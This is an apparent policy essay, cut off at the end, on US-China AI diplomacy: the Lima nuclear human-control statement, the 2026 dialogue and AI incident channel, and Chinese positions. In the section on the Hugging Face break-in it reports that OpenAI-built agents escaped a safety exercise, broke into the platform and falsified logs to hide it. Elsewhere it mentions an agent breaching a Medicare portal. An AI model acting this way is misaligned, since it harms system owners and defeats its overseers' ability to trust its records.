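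But AI can influence a decision without making it. Suppose a warning system reports with 97 per cent confidence that 30 missiles are approaching, and the software recommends a response. The president has ten minutes to decide. If the president approves the recommendation, a human has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. Yet the software may have mistaken a sensor fault for an attack, and the president has no time to check. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Some of that information may come from conventional forces and intelligence systems far outside the traditional nuclear network.

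The presidents didn't define "human control" either, and the two glossaries show how they might understand it differently. The American glossary's entry on "meaningful human control" requires informed, conscious decisions by people with enough information to judge whether their actions are lawful. The Chinese experts noted that this isn't an official military term and understood it as human confirmation at critical points, such as before a strike. The president in the example has confirmed the strike, which meets the Chinese test but perhaps not the American one. Both entries concern weapons in general, so neither is an official reading of the Lima sentence.

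The statement has no provisions for verification, and neither government promised to describe its systems or let outsiders inspect them. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections applies strongly here, because anyone who examined the software in a nuclear command system would also learn how to attack it. Mennesson and Harjani found that both countries were still opaque about AI's role in these systems nearly a year after Lima.

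The narrow wording may have made agreement possible. The Seoul text referred to "all actions" and was written for many countries, while the Lima text covered one decision and let Xi deal directly with Biden. China's leaders could also present the sentence as part of a broader effort to keep relations stable during the US presidential transition, which would fit the choice of a North America department to lead at Geneva. These explanations are guesses, though. When a reporter asked how China's position had changed, Sullivan said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024)).

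### Did Lima change anything?

Sullivan told reporters after the meeting that there was no imminent danger of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He said the risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas, and that an obvious principle was a good place to start. In 2026 he called the statement "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI".

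MacCarthy and Schonander think the presidents agreed on less than the Lima statement suggests. They argue that each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and would have done so whatever the other did. In their view, the two sides negotiated only "the timing and context of the announcement".

This is a convincing description of American policy. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the Biden administration had set its own rule in a national security memorandum a month before Lima. The evidence about China is less clear, because Beijing had refused to commit to the same principle. But a government can follow a policy without announcing it, and China had been reluctant to hold nuclear arms talks at all. It may have worried that agreeing to one principle would lead to demands for more.

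MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that Lima didn't change what either country was doing, but they make the announcement sound easier than it was. If China already had the policy, its concession was agreeing to say so publicly, and Washington had waited about a year for that.

The announcement could still have corrected a misperception. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) considers it helpful because it reduced concerns about automation in nuclear decisions. A calculation with invented numbers suggests that most of the reassurance may have come from ending China's refusal. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China plans to automate a launch decision. It also thinks China would agree to the statement 80 per cent of the time if it had such a plan, to hide it, and 95 per cent of the time if it did not. Washington's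 estimate would then fall only to about 4 per cent if China agreed, but rise to about 17 per cent if China refused.

If China had agreed, that would have removed a reason for alarm but proved little. But its refusal would be less alarming if countries without such plans often refuse for other reasons. If those countries agreed only half the time, and a country with a plan agreed 40 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise the estimated chance that China had such a plan only to about 6 per cent. China's dislike of nuclear talks makes it quite plausible that refusals for other reasons are common, and in that case there was never much of a misperception for the Lima statement to correct.

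Chatham House proposes that one country could share its assessment of a particular military AI system and how it might lead to nuclear escalation, and the other could comment on or correct its assumptions. This would reveal more without requiring either country to accept a limit. However, each would have to decide how much to disclose about its own systems, the subject on which the two governments have been least forthcoming.

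Sullivan's claim that Lima broke a seal depends on what followed. Asked in Lima whether Trump would honour the understanding, Sullivan told reporters that the incoming administration had given no assurances. When interest in talks revived in 2026, the Los Angeles Times and MacCarthy and Schonander traced it to Anthropic's Mythos, a new American model that could find serious flaws in software. Lima may have made it easier for officials to propose talks, but alarm about Mythos explains the timing much better.

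## The US-China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April 2026, and by late November Trump and Xi had discussed AI at three summits. The only written results were a dialogue, a date for its next meeting, and one sentence promising a channel for AI incidents. More ambitious statements, including one about military decisions, come from speeches and interviews.

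### Three summits and a trade negotiation

The first summit was in Beijing in mid-May. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The presidents left the form of the talks open. Before the second summit, in Washington, Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda.

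On 20 September, a few days before that summit, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

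In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation turned to export controls almost at once. The change since then may reflect greater Chinese interest in AI risk, but a simpler explanation is that the later AI session took place during four days of trade talks, so He had other opportunities to complain about chips.

China's Commerce Ministry counts that session as the dialogue's first and places it within the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In its summary of the Washington summit, the White House promised a "next exchange", which fits the Chinese count better than the American description of the November talks as the first.

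After the Washington summit ended on 25 September, both governments announced that they would set up an incident channel. Beijing had accepted the American idea within a week, at least in principle. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether it was working. Chinese summaries of two other meetings around that time don't mention AI. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) describes a call on 6 November between Vice Premier He, Bessent and the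 US Trade Representative. The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026) describes the first meeting of a new trade council, held a week later. Such summaries omit a lot, so AI may still have come up.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Both governments had promised in September to hold another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate working session.

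Whether the United States and China kept the September promise depends partly on what counts as an exchange. In *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the Korea Times took the promise to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent said would advance the dialogue. A conversation between the two presidents could satisfy the text even if no AI specialists took part.

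### The September texts compared

After the Washington summit, China published eight points, given in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the White House published a fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item; the text uses "AI" |
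| Dialogue | The countries "established" an SI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue for the same purpose |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military crisis communication | Not mentioned | A memorandum "as soon as possible" |
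| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated talks between the United States, Russia and China | Not mentioned |

The White House and Chinese texts match almost word for word on the dialogue and the channel, apart from the name. They differ more on Iran. The White House wrote that the leaders agreed Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese text says Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. Officials probably negotiated the AI sentences together, and each government then used its own term.

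Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The two governments had just created a dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, and their public accounts differed on whether they had agreed on its name. The difference does little harm as long as both governments treat the two terms as synonyms.

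"By November" is also ambiguous, since it could mean before the month begins. China's Commerce Ministry was clearer, saying the next session would take place "before the end of November", according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Neither text specifies who would run the incident channel or how quickly anyone would have to use it. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The 1963 hotline memorandum was far more specific. The September sentence is a joint commitment, but only to create something, and it sets no deadline, so either government could spend a year discussing the details without breaking it.

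### Humans in military decisions

The understanding about military AI comes from Bessent's CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

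The three versions promise different things. Some warships carry guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. The first version would forbid automatic firing. The other two would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile isn't a major operation. The interview doesn't show which version, if any, the presidents had in mind.

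Bessent was at Trump's side when the meeting opened, so he was in a good position to know what they said. But the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and China's account is vaguer. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reported that China's version was to keep AI "always under human control". Trump said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details.

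Xi had already said at the White House in September that the development of AI should always be under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The fact that China repeated the phrase in Shenzhen is therefore no evidence that it accepted anything specific about its armed forces. The Lima statement of 2024 is much better evidence of an agreement, because both governments published the same sentence.

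Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Liao also saw a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors might start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios would be a good use of the dialogue, because officials can't easily say which decisions are "major" until they consider specific ones.

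### The parts of an incident channel

Outside experts have had to work out most of the design. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a government could share only the incidents it happened to learn about.

The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

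An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that in one year American agents accidentally break into 200 Chinese systems. Five intrusions cause serious harm, and another ten do no damage but look to Chinese analysts like preparations for an attack. Triolo's trigger would produce 200 notices and Chan's only five. Chan's would miss all ten intrusions that China might mistake for an attack, because an intrusion can look threatening without doing any damage.

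Triolo's trigger would catch those ten, and frequent notices would give the staff practice, as missile notices did at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. But it would reveal to Beijing 200 mistakes by American companies and how American agents got in each time. A compromise would require notice whenever an agent enters a listed type of system, such as a power grid, a hospital or a military network, whether or not it does any damage. Officials could then judge an incident without agreeing on its cause, as they can under the naval rule against aiming guns at another ship.

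Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better because a government won't announce its own attack, although it might warn the other about a criminal group. Yeni Şafak reported that Bessent has suggested the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups.

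The channel also needs people to receive the notices. Triolo suggests technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, proposed designated points of contact, an agreed classification of incidents, and emergency procedures (The Straits Times). Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but network defenders trace intrusions, so the office receiving the notices would need to be able to reach those defenders at any hour.

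A useful notice would include the developer, the model, when the agent gained access, the internet addresses it used, the systems it reached, and whether anyone had stopped it. On a standard form, staff could leave unknown details blank and fill them in later instead of waiting for a complete account.

Such details would also make a notice easier to believe. If the notice lists the addresses, the other side's analysts can find the traffic in their own records and check that it has stopped. A government that was really attacking could send the same notice, but it would have to expose its hackers' access and give it up. A government reporting an accident would lose almost nothing by doing this. A checkable notice is therefore the kind of signal Kydd described.

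The channel needs a deadline for answering the receiving government's questions. Most of the messages the United States and Russia exchanged over their cyber channel in 2016 had no substance. Officials could also meet a few months after each incident to review what had happened, as Soviet and American naval officers did.

Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings, modelled partly on the 1998 maritime agreement. Their proposal fits well with Ruhl's proposal for a duty to warn, because a review at these meetings is more useful if officials can ask whether a government gave the warning it owed.

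### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Suppose they had instead broken into a similar platform in Hangzhou, used by Chinese banks and ministries, and that the incident channel had already been working.

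OpenAI would first have to discover the break-in. If the agents had altered the records of the exercise, OpenAI's staff might believe for some time that nothing had left the test environment. Once the company knew, it would have to tell the US government.

An earlier case suggests that discovering an incident and reporting it can both take a long time. Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Late discovery, late reporting or both could explain the delay, which occurred even though Australia is a close American ally. A channel between governments would not have sped up either step.

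American officials would next decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. It would meet Triolo's threshold, but if the agents had only copied files, it would not meet Chan's. Intelligence agencies might object that a notice would confirm what the agents could do.

Suppose discovery takes three days, the company's lawyers take two, the American review takes one, the message takes five minutes, and Chinese officials need half a day to get it to the right analysts. The whole process takes about six and a half days. Doubling the speed of the line would save two and a half minutes, while requiring companies to report within 12 hours of discovery would save a day and a half.

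By then the Chinese analysts would probably have seen the intrusion, so the first message might well be a question from Beijing. The American office would need an up-to-date list of contacts at the AI companies, and the legal power to demand an answer, to find out which company was running agents from the listed addresses. If it took a week to reply, Chinese officials could use that time to prepare a response to what they thought was an attack. The reply would also have to reach the people watching the intrusion, or it would be useless, as Norway's rocket notice was in 1995.

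Chinese officials would then ask for the logs. In this case the agents had falsified some of them, so even an honest handover could look like an American forgery. Billing and data-centre traffic records would be better evidence if the agents couldn't have changed them. Letting Chinese analysts choose when the agents shut down would also help.

At the later review, China would probably ask why agents in a safety exercise could reach the open internet and what OpenAI had since changed. These questions concern how American companies test their models. The two governments would have used the channel to correct a misperception, but they would also have begun to discuss rules, which the September texts don't mention.

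### The military memorandum

According to the Chinese text of September, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributes the announcement to China's foreign ministry. The announcement is notable because China's defence minister refused an American crisis call in 2023, but a promise to conclude a memorandum doesn't show how China would behave in a crisis.

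The two channels could overlap. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese military supply network, the AI office would report an accident while Chinese officers waited to hear from the Pentagon. If the Pentagon said nothing, or an American officer who hadn't heard about the agent denied everything, the Chinese officers would have reason to doubt the AI office's notice. The two governments could reduce this risk by sending every notice that involved a military system through both channels.

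### What strains the channel

Triolo thinks the AI channel could remain useful when tension is high, but only if the two sides protect the sensitive information shared through it. A short notice may reveal how capable a model is and which security flaw it found, but it need not explain how a company trained the model. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was at least a year ahead and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up" (CBS News). Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which would probably reveal more than a notice and be harder to reconcile with Trump's view.

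American accusations of model copying are another source of mistrust. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and China called the accusation groundless (The Straits Times).

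Some of the same firms would have to report China's incidents. If an agent built by one of them broke into an American hospital, US officials would ask how the company had built and tested it. The answers might help American agencies prove copying and justify new sanctions, so the firm would have good reason to say as little as possible. The governments could agree to use information from the channel only for handling incidents, but neither could easily check whether the other had done so.

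On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The presidents met anyway and pledged more cooperation on AI, so the dialogue can survive at least some friction over chips.

An AI channel would be more vulnerable to a breakdown in trade relations. The Chinese government places the dialogue within the trade consultations, and the current trade truce expires in January. China suspended the maritime meetings over Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI channel over tariffs. But the trade teams had held eight rounds of consultations by September, so these officials are at least used to talking to each other.

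Trump has also refused to slow AI development. Before the Washington summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and afterwards he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". This rules out limits on development for now, but not an incident channel, which doesn't slow anyone down. Faster deployment may also mean more incidents to report. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage and notes that the plans so far don't involve the companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

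Another difficulty arose on 5 December, when *Hackeri asociați cu China ar fi folosit inteligența artificială* (Dumitrescu, 2026) relayed a New York Times story that hackers linked to China had used an AI tool called Artex to attack networks used by the CIA and FBI. The tool can reportedly automate attacks on several organisations in quick succession. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation and called for more dialogue and new international norms.

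If the story is true, the attack was deliberate, and an incident channel would not have prevented it. But to its victims, an attack with such a tool may look much like a runaway swarm of agents, since both could produce many fast intrusions from the same country. The next time Beijing reports that a Chinese company has lost control of its agents, American officials will want to know whether it was really an accident.

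## What Chinese officials and scholars want from the talks

By early September 2026, three weeks before the Washington summit, the Chinese government had still not published an agenda for its AI talks with the United States. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that this left Washington to shape much of the discussion. Outsiders have to infer China's aims from speeches, state media and scholarly articles, but only officials speak for the government. State media sometimes float positions that the government can later disown, and scholars may not know what it would accept.

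### Human control without "overstretched" security

The most authoritative statement of China's position is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI must always stay under human control (gov.cn, 2026). In the same passage, he urged all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Xi (2026) also said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures to prevent loss of control.

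Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. At least in public, then, China's leaders no longer treat losing control of AI as the academic worry their delegation reportedly considered it in Geneva in 2024.

The phrase about national security refers mainly to American limits on technology. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some countries cite national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that relayed a Washington Post report. China's official position therefore combines a warning about a shared danger with a complaint about the United States, and an American negotiator who raises the danger will probably hear the complaint too.

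Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* took this as a sign that China might discuss more than Bessent's main topic at the time, which was keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. The remark suggests an interest in testing models before release but not in slowing down, since checking the brakes doesn't limit how fast someone drives afterwards.

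### Scepticism about a slowdown

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made his remark about "fear-mongering" and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Many people took this as a rejection of any slowdown, but in Xinhua's account he didn't say what China would do if the United States slowed down first.

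*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese officials were reacting mostly to what Amodei wrote about China. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but officials didn't respond. Official attacks began within days of Amodei's essay, which also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models, and described the Chinese Communist Party as authoritarian.

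The contrast supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the September essay, so Beijing may have responded because the idea was suddenly prominent. Sheehan and Zhuang also found that many people in China's technology and policy circles were sceptical but not hostile. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted a slowdown was feasible. A few influential people told them privately that they were interested in slowing development as one response to frontier risks. This is evidence that opinion is divided, but we can't tell from anonymous conversations how much influence the interested group has.

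Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, took a firmer line in public at a Hong Kong forum reported in December. "Development is paramount", he said, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to Amodei's. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, pointed out that a company may not know in advance that its model will exceed those limits.

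### The two conditions in the CCTV post

The most specific Chinese demands appeared on 30 August in *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Most of the post accuses Anthropic of secretly collecting users' data and trying to define safety for everyone else, but it ends with two principles for the talks.

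The first is that the two countries must separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, using a definition both accept. In return, the writers proposed that the two sides could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause serious harm.

Suppose a Chinese company plans to release a model that anyone can download free, and that is nearly as good as the best American models and can find weaknesses in banking software. American officials call it a threat, and Chinese officials suspect them of protecting American companies from a cheaper rival. Under the first principle, both governments would give the model an agreed hacking test. If it scored above a set level, the company would have to remove the ability or withhold the model. The same rule would apply to American companies. If the model scored below that level, the American government would have to accept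 the competition.

Such a rule could hurt Chinese companies, which rely heavily on free releases and can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If Beijing meant the offer seriously, it was considering a real limit on its own industry.

Xie Hui of the China Institute of International Studies, a state think tank, applied the same principle to military technology. In an article for the state website China.com.cn on 30 September, Xie noted that a Reuters report presented China's humanoid robots as preparation for war but also mentioned similar research by the US Army. Xie asked whether outsiders were judging the risk by how a country uses the technology or by which country has it. If they are concerned about how it is used, every country with military AI should discuss human control, miscalculation and responsibility for accidents under the same standard.

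The CCTV post's second principle is that American rules must bind American companies first. The post says that before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks, Washington should investigate its own companies, publish how they identify users, and have third parties audit them. Only then could the two sides begin substantive discussions.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has already mostly met this demand. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two advanced models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Chinese models that anyone can download, by contrast, are exempt from the American review framework.

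That judgement is too generous. The review framework is secret, so Chinese officials can't tell how strictly it treats American companies. The Illinois audits are more than a year away, and none of these measures deals with the post's complaint about users' data. In Kydd's terms, Washington could send a good signal by restraining its own companies, because a government that only wanted to hold China back would be reluctant to do so, but the signal works only if Chinese officials can see the restraint.

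China didn't insist on its conditions for long. Three weeks after the post, it held an AI session with Bessent, and within another week it accepted an incident channel, even though the American rules were still secret. Either the conditions were an opening position, or they apply only to limits on models.

### What the scholars propose

Xiao said in May that a "sweeping cooperation framework" was "unrealistic" and that the two countries should choose narrow subjects where both clearly face the same risk. In September, Xiao said the dialogue was for "managing shared risks, reducing misunderstandings", building technical confidence and preventing avoidable crises. One of Xiao's examples was the Hugging Face break-in, which engineers contained partly with an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

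Xiao proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. This is because officials have the authority to handle a crisis, but most people who understand frontier models work for companies and universities, and a hotline between leaders wouldn't connect the two groups. A joint technical working group could also meet regularly to compare methods for testing models, classifying risks and reporting incidents.

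Several scholars want the governments to practise handling AI risks. Xiao suggested joint or parallel exercises, and Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), another state think tank, suggested working through extreme risks together. In a parallel exercise, each government could respond separately to the same imaginary accident and then tell the other what it had decided, without either having to show the other an AI model. For example, American officials might learn that their Chinese counterparts would disconnect a power grid within an hour. Xiao also wants talks on terminology, which CISS and Brookings have already begun unofficially.

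Other proposals would require promises. Xiao suggests a list of the types of infrastructure that AI-enabled hackers must leave alone, and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. A list of protected targets would avoid one problem with the 2015 pledge, because investigators would not have to prove why hackers had entered a hospital's network, though they would still have to show who did it.

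Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and adding detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and favours "red lines" that both countries accept. Li goes further and wants multilateral rules to limit how intense the competition can become, but doesn't explain how anyone would measure that.

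Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incident reports and model testing if they are reciprocal, but says China would refuse to be "folded passively" into review systems that the United States had designed alone. Cai also wants the talks to stay limited to high-risk subjects, so that neither side can use safety as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchanges.

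These scholars may be more interested in frontier risks than the officials they advise. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks, reports that Chinese policymakers and companies were still focused mainly on matters such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright.

### Why a country that is behind distrusts limits

Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials saw American proposals as a trap makes sense if China is trying to catch up. Geopolitechs cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models were on average about seven months behind American ones in spring 2026. Suppose the gap is closing by one month every quarter. After another year of development, China would be three months behind. If both countries instead stopped development for that year, China would still be seven months behind when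 they resumed. The pause would leave China four months further behind than it would otherwise have been, even if the Americans kept their word.

A ceiling on capability, unlike a pause, would erase the American lead. If neither country could build anything more capable than today's best American model, China would catch up in a little over five months. The country that is behind should therefore fear a pause much more than a ceiling. Amodei's plan would look worse to Beijing than either, because it combined slower development with tighter chip controls intended to preserve the American lead. In Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua gave the usual Chinese interpretation, that a company that finds it harder to keep its lead wants all its rivals to slow down.

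Washington has a similar worry. Geopolitechs notes that if only American companies must submit their best models for review before release, Chinese companies will catch up faster during the wait. American officials therefore have a reason to want China to require reviews too that is unrelated to holding China back, but the two motives look alike to Beijing.

Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations could let American intelligence study Chinese companies and the government data they hold. They are likely to refuse "white-box" inspection, in which outsiders examine a model's weights, code and training data. "Black-box" promises, which give outsiders no such access, are hard to verify. Joint testing of released models, however, might require more new access from American companies than from Chinese ones, because anyone can already download and test many Chinese models, while the leading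 American ones are closed.

Chinese observers also doubt that American promises would last. Congress or a later president could abandon a deal, and Chinese analysts worry that Washington might then use whatever China had disclosed as evidence that it was "non-compliant". If the Chinese government expects this, it has reason to prefer steps it can reverse quickly, such as contact points and exercises.

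Bessent gave a different explanation in May, saying that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to TechCentral (2026). Some Chinese observers make a similar argument about Washington, saying that it seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large.

These accounts are compatible if they concern different limits. A country that is behind may want to restrict how the leading country uses its best models but reject restrictions on building them. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious that Mythos could be used as a weapon against China. Xiao's protected targets would reduce that danger without slowing any Chinese company. But Li describes the two countries as evenly matched, and if China's leaders agree, fear of a permanent American lead can explain only part of their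 caution.

### Whether China is seeking delay or concessions

American critics suspect China of using safety talks to gain time or to win access to chips, as its delegation seemed to do in Geneva. Some recent evidence supports this suspicion. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials question why Anthropic denies China ordinary access to its models. Xiao thinks talks would go better if Washington avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The second CCTV condition also doesn't define when American rules are strict enough, so Beijing could always ask for stricter ones before discussing limits.

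Chinese scholars have answered the charge about chips indirectly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* reports that one of them, Sun, suggested in May that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. Neither CCTV condition requires an end to export controls, and China agreed to an AI channel without visibly getting anything on chips in return, though it could also press for chip concessions in the trade talks.

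The evidence that China is stalling is also mixed. According to Bloomberg, Chinese officials were still asking in July what the agenda was, partly so they could decide whom to send. That could be stalling or ordinary preparation. Their quick acceptance of the incident channel counts against stalling, at least on measures that require little sacrifice from China. Nobody has tested whether they would accept measures that require more. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and the Center for American Progress proposed that American officials ask them directly whether they would.

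### Communication with Washington, rules through the United Nations

On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo said China wanted to keep talking to the United States, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He described the talks as part of a stable relationship between the two countries. On this account, the dialogue is mostly for correcting misperceptions, and general rules should be made elsewhere.

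China has a diplomatic reason for this division. Geopolitechs explains that a framework designed by two powers would complicate Beijing's claim to represent developing countries. But negotiations among nearly 200 governments would probably take much longer, which might appeal to a government reluctant to accept limits.

Chinese support for joint commitments is conditional. The CCTV post offered shared restrictions if both countries set the limits together, and Sun and Li want red lines. Correcting misperceptions has broader support, because even scholars who distrust American motives want incident reports and contact points. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that the governments should now agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

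Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously. But she doubts it would share much after a serious accident of its own, because its handling of COVID-19 suggests it would "shut the door." A pandemic is an imperfect comparison, since an AI agent loose in American networks would leave traces that American analysts could find. Silence would then make an accident look more like an attack, so Beijing would have a strong reason to explain what happened. It would have much less reason to report an accident that stayed inside China, even if the same fault could occur in American models.

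## The dispute over what the talks should aim for

American writers on the dialogue mostly agree that the two governments should meet, but they disagree about what officials should do there. Some want the two sides only to compare what they know about dangerous AI. Others want joint commitments, ranging from an emergency line to slower development of frontier models. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines. After the May summit, Semafor quoted the Republican senator James Lankford in favour of a dialogue that might lead to "some kind of international agreement". The Democrat Andy Kim was open to talks but wanted details, while Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, expected China to use them to steal intellectual property.

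### Talks without agreements

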